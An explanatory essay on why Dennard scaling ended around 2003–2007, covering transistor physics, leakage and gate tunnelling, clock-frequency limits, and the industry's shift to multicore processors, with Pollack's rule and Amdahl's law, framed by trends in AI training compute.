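# The End of Dennard Scaling and the Shift to Parallel Processors

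## Background: transistors, clocks, and two kinds of AI program

Dennard scaling is a rule about transistors, the microscopic switches inside every computer chip. If a transistor's dimensions and voltages all shrink by the same factor, the power used by each square millimetre of chip stays constant. For about thirty years, chip makers relied on this rule to make each new processor faster without producing too much heat. In the mid-2000s the rule stopped holding. Processors stopped getting faster in the old way, and the industry turned to chips that do many pieces of work at the same time, the kind that modern AI runs on.

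The break is clearest in clock frequency, the number of basic steps a processor takes per second. Intel's 486 processor came out in 1989 at 25 megahertz, or 25 million steps a second, according to a chart of the company's chips (Intel, 2012). A Pentium 4 from November 2002 ran at 3.06 gigahertz, according to Intel's *Microprocessor Quick Reference Guide*. That is about 120 times as fast, or growth of roughly 42% a year. The next doubling took 21 years. In March 2024 Intel (2024) announced what it called the world's fastest desktop processor, with a top frequency of 6.2 gigahertz, which the chip does not hold under every load. At the old rate of growth, the 2024 chip would have run at more than 5,000 gigahertz.

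The amount of computing used to train AI models kept growing after clock speeds leveled off. The research group Epoch AI estimates it for well-known models, usually in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. AlexNet, an image-recognition program from the University of Toronto, took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train in 2012. Grok 4, which the company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, about a billion times as many. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training computation for the largest language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, about 10,000-fold in all.

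These figures count total operations across all the chips used, for as long as they run, so they can grow even when clock speeds do not. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending and a smaller part to better hardware. Spending is only a partial explanation, because no amount of money could have bought a 5,000-gigahertz processor. It could buy more processors or bigger ones, but extra processors help only with work that many of them can share.

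### Switches and clocks

A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. The voltage on one of its terminals, the gate, controls whether current can flow between the other two. A few transistors can form a logic gate (an unrelated use of the word), a circuit whose output depends on its inputs. A high voltage stands for 1 and a low voltage for 0. An inverter has two transistors and turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. A NAND gate has four, and its output is 0 only when both its inputs are 1. Engineers can build any digital circuit, including one that adds two numbers, out of enough NAND gates.

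Gates take a moment to settle after their inputs change, and a long chain takes longer than a short one. A processor therefore uses a clock. At each tick, storage circuits capture the results so far and feed them into the next stretch of gates, which must settle before the following tick. At 3 gigahertz, the gates have a third of a nanosecond to settle, the time light takes to travel ten centimetres.

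Chip makers raised clock frequency in two ways, by making gates faster and by putting fewer gates between one tick and the next. In *CPU DB*, Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues assembled a database of 790 processors and found that clock frequency rose 200-fold from Intel's 386, of 1985, to the Pentium 4. They estimate that if frequency had risen only as fast as gate speed, processors in 2012 would have run at around 500 megahertz. The rest of the increase came largely from splitting the work into smaller stages. The 386 handled an instruction in two stages, and a late Pentium 4 in more than thirty. More stages allowed a faster clock but wasted energy, and designers later went back to doing more work per tick. Clock frequency therefore stalled partly because designers had split the work too finely and then reversed course, even though gates kept getting faster.

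So frequency is a rough guide to speed. Single-thread performance, which is how fast one core runs one stream of instructions, is a better one. A core is a complete processor. Desktop chips had one core until the mid-2000s, and Intel's 2024 chip has 24. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) tracked single-thread performance with standard test programs and found gains of more than 50% a year until about 2004, and much smaller gains afterwards. It attributes the slower growth in clock frequency mainly to power. Danowitz and colleagues add that single cores still improved with each new design after 2005, though they warn that cleverer software inflates some of the scores. Both measures show a break, but clock frequency makes it look more complete than it was.

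Two more terms will come up often. A process generation is one step in chip manufacturing, which traditionally shrinks linear dimensions by a factor of about 1.4 and so halves the area of a transistor. The 386 belonged to the 1.5-micrometre generation, and Intel's 2012 processors to the 22-nanometre one, with a new generation every two or three years in between. (The names of recent generations no longer match any physical length on the chip.)

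Memory stores the numbers that the processor is not working on. A little of it, the cache, is on the processor chip and is quick to reach; most of it is on separate chips and is slow to reach. The delay in reaching those chips has shrunk only slowly, so a processor with a faster clock spends more ticks waiting for data, and doubling the clock speed does not usually double performance. By a rule of thumb that Danowitz and colleagues use, the cache has to grow fourfold each time the clock speed doubles to keep the share of time lost to waiting constant.

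### What switching costs

Every wire and every transistor gate on a chip holds a little electric charge. Turning a 0 into a 1 means filling it up, turning the 1 back into a 0 means draining it, and the energy ends up as heat. The power that goes into all this is the switching power:

P = aCV²f

Here f is the clock frequency, V is the supply voltage, and C is the capacitance, the charge the circuit has to move for each volt. The activity factor, a, is the probability that a given point in the circuit switches in a given tick; most of a chip is idle on most ticks. The formula leaves out leakage, the small current that flows through transistors that should be off. Danowitz and colleagues put leakage power at around 30% of the switching power in a well-optimised design.

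Voltage has the strongest effect on a processor's power use because power is proportional to the square of the voltage. Processors ran at 5 volts until the early 1990s. The same circuit at 1 volt and the same frequency would use a twenty-fifth of the power.

All four quantities in the power formula changed between the 386 and the Pentium 4. Features became 16 times smaller, so 256 times as many transistors fit into a square millimetre. Each had about a sixteenth of the capacitance, so C per square millimetre rose 16-fold. Voltage fell by a factor of four, which divides the power by 16. These two changes cancel out, so the 200-fold rise in frequency should have raised heat per square millimetre 200-fold. Danowitz and colleagues find that it rose about 32-fold, and credit the difference to economies in the design, such as switching off the clock in idle parts of the chip, which lowers a. Even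 that was a large increase, and by about 2005 heat had become the limit on what designers could build. They called this limit the power wall.

### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

People often confuse Moore's law with Dennard scaling, and for thirty years this did little harm. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, estimated that the number doubled every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Dennard scaling, from a 1974 paper by Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM, concerns how much power the transistors use.

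While both held, a chip with twice the transistors was also faster, and people came to use "Moore's law" loosely for growth in both transistor count and speed. The popular version, in which computers double in speed every 18 months, comes from another Intel executive, David House, who based his performance forecast on chips having both more transistors and faster ones.

Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and the largest chips half a century later had 54 billion (Jani 2021, *50 Billion Transistors in 50 Years*). The count therefore doubled between 24 and 25 times, or once every two years, in line with Moore's law. Shrinking transistors account for much of the growth, but not all of it. According to *CPU DB*, the area of a transistor shrank almost 4,000-fold in the 25 years after the 386, while the number on a chip grew 16,000-fold. The number grew faster because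 chips also became larger and, for most of that time, their layouts became denser.

The figures from Intel's chart show the two trends coming apart.

| Year | Processor | Transistors | Clock frequency at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 386 | 275,000 | 16 MHz |
| 1989 | 486 | 1.2 million | 25 MHz |
| 1993 | Pentium | 3.1 million | 66 MHz |
| 2000 | Pentium 4 | 42 million | 1.5 GHz |
| 2006 | Core 2 Duo | 291 million | 2.66 GHz |
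| 2010 | Core, 2nd generation | 1.16 billion | 3.8 GHz |
| 2012 | Core, 3rd generation | 1.4 billion | 2.9 GHz |

From 1985 to 2000, the transistor count rose about 150-fold and the clock speed more than 90-fold. Over the next twelve years, the transistor count rose another 33-fold, but the clock speed did not quite double.

Moore's law ran into separate problems later. In lecture slides, the computer architect John Hennessy (2020) lists its slowdown and the end of Dennard scaling as separate changes. He says the end of Dennard scaling made power the main constraint on a design, while the slowdown of Moore's law meant that extra transistors cost significant money even when unused. Rupp, writing in about 2018 in *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data*, was more optimistic. He found that transistor counts were still growing exponentially and expected the additional transistors to go into more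 cores. The two use different evidence. Hennessy looks at Intel's chips and the cost per transistor, while Rupp plots the highest transistor counts that any maker had disclosed. In both accounts, chip makers after 2005 had a growing supply of transistors and no easy way to run them faster.

### Serial and parallel work, and two kinds of program

Whether extra transistors help depends on the work. Suppose ten people knit at the same speed. Together they finish ten scarves in the time one person needs for one, because no scarf depends on another. This is parallel work. If all ten are assigned to a single scarf, nine sit idle, because each row hangs from the row before it. Each row is a serial step, meaning it cannot start until the previous one has finished. Doubling the knitting speed would halve the time in both cases. A rising clock speed had the same effect, speeding up almost every program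 without the programmer changing a line. Adding cores is like adding knitters, so it speeds up only the work that can be done in parallel.

AI programs come in two broad kinds, and they differ a good deal in how much of their work resembles the ten scarves.

A neural network is a long calculation in layers. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in a photograph. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every input by its own weight for that input, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The results are the inputs to the second layer, and so on, until the last layer produces the output, such as one score for "cat" and another for "dog". A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights. It runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the right answer, works out what small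 change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes, over and over. The arithmetic is simple, but there is a lot of it. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has a million weights, so one pass through it takes a million multiplications and about as many additions.

A symbolic program applies rules written by people to structures that a person could read, such as a chess position, a logical formula or a list of facts about a patient. A classic chess program stores the board as a table of pieces and squares and uses the rules of the game to list the legal moves, then the replies to each move, then the replies to those. This produces a tree of possible games, which the program searches for a line of play that ends well. An expert system, the kind of symbolic program that businesses took up in the 1980s, chains together if-then rules such as "if the patient has a fever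 and a stiff neck, consider meningitis." The typical step in a symbolic program is a comparison followed by a choice of what to look at next, with little arithmetic. Some systems mix the two kinds of program. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, searched a tree of moves and used neural networks to pick out the branches worth exploring.

Both kinds of program are older than the power wall, and both ran faster without changes to their code as long as clock speeds kept rising. Why did clock speeds stall when transistor counts did not? Did the parallel chips that followed favour neural networks enough to explain their success over the other kind of program? If so, how much can forecasters learn from hardware trends about where AI goes next?

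## How Dennard scaling worked and why it stopped

Dennard scaling began as a way to make cheap computer memory. In 1970 IBM wanted a chip to fill the gap between cheap, slow magnetic disks and fast, expensive main memory. Critchlow (1999), in *MOSFET Scaling*, recalls a target of a thousandth of a cent per bit, about a thousandth of what main memory then cost. Critchlow ran the department that took on the job, and Robert Dennard managed a small group in it.

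The target required transistors with features of about one micrometre, five times smaller than the existing ones. Critchlow and Dennard decided to shrink a transistor they already understood instead of designing a new one. Within a few days, Dennard and his colleague Fritz Gaensslen had worked out the rules for doing it. When Dennard presented them at a conference in 1972, many in the audience laughed at his proposal for an insulating layer just 20 nanometres thick, though thirty years later Intel was making layers of 1.2 nanometres.

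### The rules of 1974

Current in a transistor flows between two terminals, the source and the drain, through a strip of silicon called the channel. The gate sits above the channel on a thin layer of insulator, and a voltage on the gate draws electrons into the channel. The threshold voltage is the gate voltage at which the transistor turns on.

The source and drain each have a depletion region around them, where their own voltage affects the silicon. If shortening the channel brings them closer together and nothing else changes, these regions reach under the gate. The gate then loses part of its control, and the transistor turns on at a lower gate voltage than the designer intended. So the depletion regions have to shrink too. Their width varies roughly with the square root of the ratio of voltage to doping, which is the concentration of impurity atoms added to silicon to control how it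 conducts.

*Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) set out the full rules. To shrink a transistor, designers divide every length, including the thickness of the insulator, and every voltage by a factor κ (the Greek letter kappa), and multiply the doping by κ. The width of the depletion regions varies with the square root of voltage over doping. That ratio falls by a factor of κ², so the width falls by a factor of κ, like the other lengths. The electric field, which is voltage divided by distance, stays the same throughout the transistor. Electrons therefore travel at the same speeds as before over shorter distances, and the thinner insulator is under no extra electrical stress.

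The table gives their results for a circuit, with the values for κ = 1.4 added.

| Quantity | Multiply by | For κ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Length, width, insulator thickness | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Doping | κ | 1.4 |
| Voltage | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Current | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Capacitance | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Delay of a circuit | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Power of a circuit | 1/κ² | 0.51 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1 |

The lower rows follow from the upper ones. Capacitance is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness. The area falls by a factor of κ² and the thickness by κ, so capacitance falls by κ. A circuit's delay is the charge it has to move divided by the current that moves it. The charge is capacitance times voltage, so it falls by κ², while the current falls by κ, which makes the circuit κ times faster. Power is voltage times current, so it falls by κ², as much as the area does. Dennard and colleagues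 concluded that a chip could hold many more circuits and need essentially no more cooling.

They tested the rules with κ = 5. The original was a typical commercial design with a 5-micrometre channel, a 100-nanometre insulator and a threshold voltage of about 2 volts. The scaled version had a 1-micrometre channel and a 20-nanometre insulator. Its curves of current against voltage, plotted with both scales divided by five, nearly matched the original's, and its threshold voltage was a fifth as high. They attributed the exact match in current to luck, because they did not know the channel lengths precisely. More accurate measurements on larger devices showed that electrons moved about 10% less easily in the more heavily doped silicon. They compared only single transistors, and they calculated the constant power density in the last row of the table rather than measuring it. According to Critchlow,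 the IBM group built a whole memory chip in 1975 by shrinking an existing one threefold.

Scaling improved wires much less than transistors. If a wire becomes κ times shorter, narrower and thinner, its resistance rises by κ and its capacitance falls by κ, so a signal takes as long to cross it as before, even though the transistors at either end are faster. Dennard and colleagues pointed this out and suggested wider wires for delivering power.

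### One generation, with and without lower voltage

The power formula, P = aCV²f, shows how much depends on voltage. Take one process generation, for which the National Research Council, in *Power Is Now Limiting Growth in Computing Performance* (2011), gives a typical κ of 1.4. Twice as many logic gates fit into a square millimetre. Each has 1/1.4 of the capacitance, the square of the voltage halves, and the clock runs 1.4 times faster. If the same fraction of gates switches in each tick, power per square millimetre changes by:

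2 × 1/1.4 × 1/2 × 1.4 = 1

The new chip has twice the gates, each 1.4 times as fast, so it can do about 2.8 times as much computing in the same area and with the same power. Now keep the voltage where it was:

2 × 1/1.4 × 1 × 1.4 = 2

Power density doubles. After five such generations it would be 32 times as high.

The second calculation assumes that the clock speeds up by a factor of only 1.4. But the same voltage across a shorter channel pulls electrons harder, and in Critchlow's idealised version of fixed-voltage scaling, circuits speed up by a factor of κ² instead of κ. A designer who used all the extra speed would raise power density by a factor of κ³, or about 2.7 per generation. Real transistors speed up less, partly because electrons in silicon approach a maximum speed.

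Chip makers kept the voltage at 5 volts for about fifteen years from the mid-1970s because other chips in the same machines used 5 volts. Critchlow recalls that systems and marketing people strongly resisted a move to 3.3 volts. A change in circuit type made the delay possible. The microprocessors of the late 1970s used NMOS circuits, in which a gate can draw current even when it is only holding a value. During the 1980s makers switched to CMOS, which pairs two types of transistor so that one of them is always off when the output is steady. Current then flows almost only while the output is changing. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) explains that this cut a processor's power about tenfold, which was enough to let makers stay at 5 volts for four process generations.

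The industry followed Dennard's rule for dimensions for about thirty years but his rule for voltage for only about ten, and accounts differ on how closely it followed the voltage rule. Horowitz and colleagues found that voltage fell roughly in proportion to feature size, at 10 volts per micrometre, from the mid-1990s until the 130-nanometre generation. Danowitz and colleagues found that it fell more slowly, roughly with the square root of feature size (their fitted exponent was 0.63).

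Mark Horowitz is an author of both papers, and much of the gap seems to come from the starting point. Under the 2005 rule, a half-micrometre chip runs at 5 volts, while in the later account voltage scaling starts at 3.3 volts in the 0.6-micrometre generation. Both trends give about 1.3 volts at 130 nanometres. From the 386 to the Pentium 4, the square root of feature size fits the voltage trend well, since features shrank 16-fold and voltage only fourfold. Designers accepted the extra heat from higher voltage in return for faster gates and more tolerance of electrical noise and of variation between transistors.

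### Why voltage stopped falling

After the 130-nanometre generation, supply voltage nearly stopped falling because transistors had become too hard to turn off.

An off transistor has an energy barrier between source and drain. Most electrons in the source have too little energy to cross it, but a few always have far more than the average, and these cross and make up the leakage current. The share of electrons with enough energy falls exponentially as the barrier rises. At room temperature, each extra 26 millivolts of barrier divides the leakage by about 2.7, and about 60 millivolts divides it by ten. These voltages are proportional to absolute temperature.

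Sixty millivolts is the best case, in which every millivolt on the gate moves the barrier by a full millivolt. Real transistors needed about 1.3 times as much when the National Research Council wrote, and a hot chip needs more again, which brings the figure to somewhere between 80 and 100 millivolts. The Council's rule of thumb is that leakage rises tenfold for each 100 millivolts taken off the threshold voltage. (In an ideal transistor the same cut would raise leakage 46-fold, but from a far lower starting point.)

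The next table applies that rule to 100 million transistors, all switched off and each 1 micrometre wide. It uses the Council's figure of about 1 microampere per micrometre of width at zero threshold voltage.

| Threshold voltage | Total leakage |
|---|---|
| 800 mV | 1 microampere |
| 400 mV | 10 milliamperes |
| 300 mV | 0.1 ampere |
| 200 mV | 1 ampere |
| 100 mV | 10 amperes |

Threshold voltages were historically around 800 millivolts. Designers could halve that and ignore the ten-thousandfold increase in leakage, because the resulting 10 milliamperes was negligible for a processor. At a threshold of 100 millivolts, the same transistors would waste 10 watts from a 1-volt supply, and the next generation would have twice as many of them. According to the National Research Council, leakage began to affect a chip's total power at the 90-nanometre generation.

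Once designers could no longer lower the threshold voltage, they had little room to lower the supply voltage without slowing the chip. The current that a transistor delivers when it is on depends on how far the supply exceeds the threshold. With a supply of 1.2 volts and a threshold of 0.3 volts, the excess is 0.9 volts. Halving the supply to 0.6 volts reduces the excess to 0.3 volts, a third as much.

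After that, designers chose the threshold and supply voltages by weighing leakage against switching power. Raising the threshold reduces leakage, but the supply then has to rise to recover the lost speed, and switching power increases with the square of the supply. Total power is lowest at the 30% leakage typical of a well-optimised design, but Horowitz and colleagues report that energy use changes by less than 10% anywhere between 20% and 100% leakage. Much of the leakage in mid-2000s chips was therefore deliberate, because a design with less of it would have used more power overall at the same speed.

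Dennard and colleagues had described the underlying problem in 1974. Below threshold, current depends exponentially on gate voltage, with the same slope in the scaled transistor as in the original. They said designers of room-temperature chips would have to accept this. They were concerned about dynamic memory, which stores each bit as a small charge behind a transistor that is off, so leakage erases the bit. They did not raise leakage as a problem for the power consumption of a whole chip, and it was not one when chips had a few thousand transistors with thresholds of 0.4 volts or more.

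They also considered making the slope scale by cooling the chip, dividing the absolute temperature by κ along with everything else. At κ = 1.4, one generation would take a chip from 27°C to −59°C, and the next to −120°C. They rejected the idea because electrons move more easily in cold silicon, which upsets the scaling of the current. The National Research Council set cooling aside because the cost of refrigeration usually outweighs the gain, except perhaps in very large computing centres, and because it makes machines harder to test and repair.

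Even with perfect transistors, the voltage rule could not have continued for long. The Council estimates that a useful switch needs an on current about 10,000 times its off current. At 60 millivolts per factor of ten, that requires a swing of 0.24 volts. Supply voltage was about 1.2 volts around 2005, according to *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor*, a history of the device. Five more generations of Dennard scaling would have lowered it to 0.22 volts, which is below that minimum. At two years per generation, the rule had about a decade left at best.

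Circuits can run with a supply voltage below the threshold voltage, where the transistors never fully turn on. Horowitz and colleagues estimate that such circuits run a hundred to a thousand times slower than an efficient low-voltage design and use about half the energy per operation.

Simply replacing the silicon would not help either, because transistors made from carbon nanotubes or graphene also work by raising and lowering an energy barrier, so they have the same limit. The 26 millivolts comes from dividing the thermal energy of a particle by the charge of one electron, so a particle with twice the charge would need half the voltage. The Council notes that nerve cells work at around 100 millivolts because of the charge on the proteins that open and close their channels.

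### Leakage through the gate

Thinner gate insulators added a second kind of leakage. Dennard scaling requires the insulator to shrink with everything else, and over four decades its thickness fell from about 100 nanometres to 1.2, which is five atoms, according to *The High-k Solution* (2007) by Bohr, Chau and two other Intel engineers. An electron has no exact position, only a spread of places where it might be. When the insulator is thinner than that spread, an electron sometimes crosses it by quantum tunnelling, appearing on the other side without the energy it would otherwise need to get there.

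In Intel's chips, a small current began to leak through the insulator with the 2001 generation. In the 2003 generation the leakage was about 100 times as strong, and Intel stopped thinning the insulator. The 65-nanometre generation that followed kept the same thickness of 1.2 nanometres. *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium based transistors*, in Physics Today, similarly reports that thinning the layer became a significant problem below about 2 nanometres.

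A thinner insulator helps the gate control the channel, so this limit on thinning made the other leakage harder to manage. But tunnelling depends on the insulator's material as well as its thickness, and engineers could change the material.

### Clocks that outran the transistors

Power would have become a problem even if voltage had kept falling on schedule, because designers were raising clock frequency faster than Dennard scaling allows. The rule gives a factor of 1.4 per generation. Horowitz and colleagues found that frequency about doubled. With full voltage scaling, that alone raises power density by 1.4 each time. If voltage also falls only with the square root of feature size, so that its square drops by 1.4 instead of 2, the sum for one generation becomes:

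2 × 1/1.4 × 1/1.4 × 2 = 2

Engineers measure a clock tick in gate delays to separate the effect of faster transistors from that of more aggressive design. The standard unit is the time an inverter takes to drive four copies of itself. If frequency had risen only with transistor speed, the number of these delays in a tick would have stayed the same. According to the National Research Council, it fell from 60–90 at the end of the 1980s to 12–25 in 2003 and 2004. The Pentium 4, with its finely divided pipelines, was the extreme case.

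The extra speed required disproportionately more power. The Council cites an analysis of Intel's designs that removes the effect of better transistors. In that analysis, a Pentium 4 would be about six times as fast as a 486 if both were built in the same technology, but it would use 23 times the power, so each instruction would take about four times the energy. Designers accepted this partly because a high clock speed helped to sell chips, and partly because the alternative, a bigger core that could run more instructions at once, was also inefficient. Intel engineers estimated that inefficiency with a rule of thumb called Pollack's rule.

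Figures from Danowitz and colleagues show that fast clocks and high voltages contributed about equally to the rise in power density. Between the 386 and the Pentium 4, features shrank 16-fold. Under Dennard's rules, frequency should also have risen 16-fold, but it rose 200-fold, about 12 times too much. The square of the voltage should have fallen 256-fold but fell only 16-fold, so it ended up 16 times too high. Together, these two factors multiply to the 200-fold rise in power density that Danowitz and colleagues calculate for an unimproved design.

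More efficient designs limited the actual rise to about 32-fold, close to the 30-fold rise that Horowitz and colleagues had reported earlier. The reduction from these designs had grown for years, but by 2012 it seemed to have levelled off at about a factor of eight.

Most of this heat built up because designers chose speed over lower voltages, not because of leakage. For most of the period, threshold voltages were high enough that designers could have lowered the supply voltage further. By the time heat had become a serious constraint, leakage had made lowering the voltage much less useful as a remedy.

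### The cooling limit and the date of the end

In the National Research Council's data for 1985 to 2010, no microprocessor uses more than about 130 watts. That is roughly what makers could cool with air at a reasonable cost in the computers of the time. The Council called it the physical limit for air cooling and said that even coming close to it takes massive heat sinks and local fans, but a larger heat sink or a faster fan removes more heat. The exact number matters less than how fast chips were approaching it. If power density doubles each generation and the chip stays the same size, a 100-watt processor becomes a 200-watt one in about two years and a 400-watt one in four.

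Published dates for the end of Dennard scaling run from 2003 to 2007 because writers use different signs of it. Paolo Gargini, who led the chip industry's technology roadmap for many years, puts the end in 2003, according to an article from the design-software company Cadence. That date roughly fits the findings of Horowitz and colleagues, who report that supply voltage levelled off from the 130-nanometre generation, or from the 180-nanometre generation in the fastest processors. Rambus, a chip company, reports a general industry consensus on 2005 to 2007, when the consequences had become obvious. The Shape of Code's blog post *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* dates the end to 2007, when clock frequency stopped rising and makers redesigned the gate.

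The earliest date given for the end of Dennard scaling is the most accurate, because the rule concerns voltage and power. The effects took a few years to show because engineers had found another way to speed up transistors. Starting with the 90-nanometre generation, Intel stretched or squeezed the silicon crystal in the channel, which lets charge move through it more easily. This strained silicon gave more current without a thinner insulator or a lower threshold voltage, so transistors kept getting faster. By 2004 Intel was cancelling processors designed for still higher clock speeds.

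### What later transistors recovered

To deal with tunnelling, Intel's 2007 redesign replaced the silicon dioxide under the gate with a hafnium compound that has a higher dielectric constant, k, a measure of how well an insulator concentrates an electric field. With twice the k, a layer can be twice as thick and still draw the same charge into the channel. Early versions performed badly because vibrations in the new material slowed the electrons passing beneath it. Bohr and colleagues solved this by making the gate out of metal, whose dense electrons screen out the vibrations.

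The new design cut leakage through the gate more than tenfold. Designers could also get either 25% more current at the same source-to-drain leakage or less than a fifth of that leakage at the same current. The insulator could again get electrically thinner with each generation, which restored one part of Dennard scaling.

Two later designs changed the shape of the transistor to give the gate more control. In a FinFET, which Intel introduced with its 22-nanometre generation in 2011, the channel is an upright fin with the gate on three sides. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate surrounds the channel completely. Better control brings the voltage needed for a tenfold change in current closer to 60 millivolts, but not below that at room temperature, because these transistors still work by raising and lowering an energy barrier. Designers can therefore lower the threshold and supply voltages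 a little for the same leakage, but they cannot keep doing so every generation.

Intel's first gate-all-around process, 18A, improves on its previous process, Intel 3, by much less than an ideal Dennard generation would. *Intel details 18A process technology*, in Tom's Hardware, reports Intel's comparison of the two using part of an Arm processor core. At 1.1 volts and the same clock frequency, the 18A version uses 36% less power, and the process fits 1.3 times as many transistors into the same area. An ideal Dennard generation would cut power by 64% at the same frequency and double the density. Intel's figures work out to about 1.6 times as much computing from the same area and power, compared with 2.8 times under Dennard scaling. Both versions ran at the same voltage, so none of the gain at 1.1 volts came from lowering the voltage.

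The new transistors help more at low voltage. Intel (2026) reports that processor cores built on 18A run about 30% faster at around 0.5 volts than cores built with FinFETs. The speedup is not due to the new transistor shape alone, because the 18A cores also get their power through wires on the back of the chip, which reduces the voltage lost on the way. Semiconductor Engineering's *VLSI 2026* (2026), which covers the same research, describes operation at such voltages as previously impractical for phones and other energy-efficient computing. Lammers, a trade journalist, similarly reports that 2-nanometre transistors from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC do best below 0.6 volts.

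A circuit at 0.5 volts uses about a sixth of the switching energy it would use at 1.2 volts, but it runs much more slowly. Intel now makes 18A chips in high volume, and its published comparisons include 0.5 volts for saving energy and 1.1 volts for speed. The higher voltage is barely below the 1.2 volts used in 2005.

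## The turn to several cores and its limits

On 7 May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to the Pentium 4, and Jayhawk, its counterpart for servers. Intel had meant Tejas to run at 7 gigahertz or more. That autumn it also gave up on a 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 that was already late. Its engineers turned to chips with two cores, and in 2005 Intel and its main rival, AMD, began selling them for ordinary PCs.

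Intel's first dual-core design was little more than two existing processors on one piece of silicon. Later designs used simpler cores, descended from a laptop chip, that used much less power. Intel rated a single-core Pentium 4 at 84 watts at 2.8 gigahertz, and a later Core 2 Duo at 65 watts with two cores at 3 gigahertz. Part of the improvement came from smaller transistors.

Sutter (2004), in *The Free Lunch Is Over*, warned programmers that their programs would no longer speed up by themselves. For thirty years designers had made processors faster by raising clock speeds, doing more work per clock cycle and enlarging caches. Of these, only larger caches would continue to help existing programs. On a dual-core processor, a program written as a single stream of instructions uses one core and leaves the other idle unless other software is running. Even a program written for both cores rarely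 runs twice as fast, because the cores lose time waiting for each other and keeping their caches consistent.

### Why two slow cores need less power than one fast one

A second core saves no power by itself. If a designer replaces one core with two copies, each at half the frequency and the original voltage, the capacitance C in the power formula P = aCV²f doubles and the frequency f halves. If the work divides evenly, the pair does as much per second as the original core and uses the same power.

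The saving comes from voltage. Gates that have twice as long to settle can work at a lower voltage, and power depends on the square of voltage. If the voltage can fall to 80% of its old value, power changes by:

2 × 0.8² × 0.5 = 0.64

The two cores do the same work with 64% of the power. They take up twice the silicon, but the number of transistors on a chip was still doubling every two years, as Moore's law predicted.

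How far the voltage can fall depends on the starting voltage. *Low Power Electronics* (Vesterbacka) reproduces an example from a 1995 paper by Chandrakasan and Brodersen, in which a circuit runs at 5 volts but needs only 2.9 volts at half speed. Two copies at half speed, plus the wiring to divide the work and collect the results, use 36% of the original power and 3.4 times the area. Splitting the circuit into two pipeline stages saves nearly as much power and needs only 1.3 times the area, but processor designers had already used pipelining to raise clock speeds. Borkar (2007), in *Thousand Core Chips*, assumed that a core at half speed could run at 70% of full voltage, in which case two such cores use about half the power of one at full speed.

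The saving shrinks as the supply voltage approaches the threshold, because a gate's speed depends on how far the supply exceeds the threshold. For example, a simplified core might have a supply of 1.2 volts and a threshold of 0.3 volts, and spend 100 watts on switching and 30 watts on leakage. If its speed is proportional to the excess voltage, here 0.9 volts, it needs an excess of 0.45 volts at half speed, so the supply can drop to 0.75 volts. The table extends this calculation to more cores with the same total throughput.

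| Cores | Supply voltage | Switching power | Total power with leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 V | 100 W | 130 W |
| 2 | 0.75 V | 39 W | 77 W |
| 4 | 0.53 V | 19 W | 72 W |
| 8 | 0.41 V | 12 W | 94 W |

Going from one core to two cuts total power by 41%, and going from two to four saves another 6%. Going to eight increases total power, because eight cores leak eight times as much current as one and there is little switching power left to save. Designers can change the best number of cores by raising the threshold voltage or switching off idle cores, but at some point adding more cores still stops saving power.

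### Pollack's rule

Instead of adding a second core, a designer could use the same transistors to make one core bigger. A bigger core can look further ahead in the program for instructions that do not depend on each other, and predict more accurately which way the program will branch. But under Pollack's rule, a core's performance grows only roughly as the square root of its complexity, so a core with four times the logic is about twice as fast. According to Borkar, doubling the logic in one core gives about 40% more performance, while two smaller cores can give 70–80% more than one.

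Danowitz and colleagues checked Pollack's rule against their processor database, after adjusting every design to the same manufacturing technology. Performance grew as core area to the power of 0.46, close to a square root, and as transistor count to the power of 0.37. Doubling the area therefore raised performance by about 38%, and doubling the transistors raised it by about 29%. They considered this close agreement with the rule, though performance grew clearly more slowly with transistor count than the rule suggests.

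Pollack's rule also makes small cores attractive. A core a twelfth the size of another should have about 29% of its performance. Borkar compared a chip with 12 large cores to one with 144 small cores, where both chips had the same number of logic transistors and used the same power. By the rule, the small cores should have about 3.5 times the total throughput. But when Borkar modelled a single program divided among all the cores, the chip with 144 small cores did badly.

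### Amdahl's law

Some of a program's work usually has to happen in order. Suppose a program takes one hour on one core, and a share s of that hour goes on serial steps. On N cores the serial part still takes s hours. The rest, 1 − s, takes (1 − s)/N hours if it divides perfectly. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Under Amdahl's law, the serial part of a program limits the speed-up from adding cores. If 5% of a one-hour job is serial, 1,000 cores reduce its time to 0.05 + 0.95/1,000, or 0.05095 hours, a speed-up of 19.6. With unlimited cores, the speed-up would approach 20, because the three minutes of serial work remain.

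| Serial share | 10 cores | 100 cores | 1,000 cores | Unlimited cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

Large servers run into these limits today. SPEC, which maintains the industry's standard test programs, lists results for two ASUS servers built with the same AMD processor. One has a single 192-core chip, and the other has two, for 384 cores. On the 2026 test of how quickly a machine finishes whole-number programs, they score 7.47 and 8.46, so the second server has twice the cores but is only 13% faster. If the score behaved like a single program under Amdahl's law, about 1.7% of the work would be serial. This is a rough estimate because the score averages several programs, the servers are different models, and communication between the chips takes some time.

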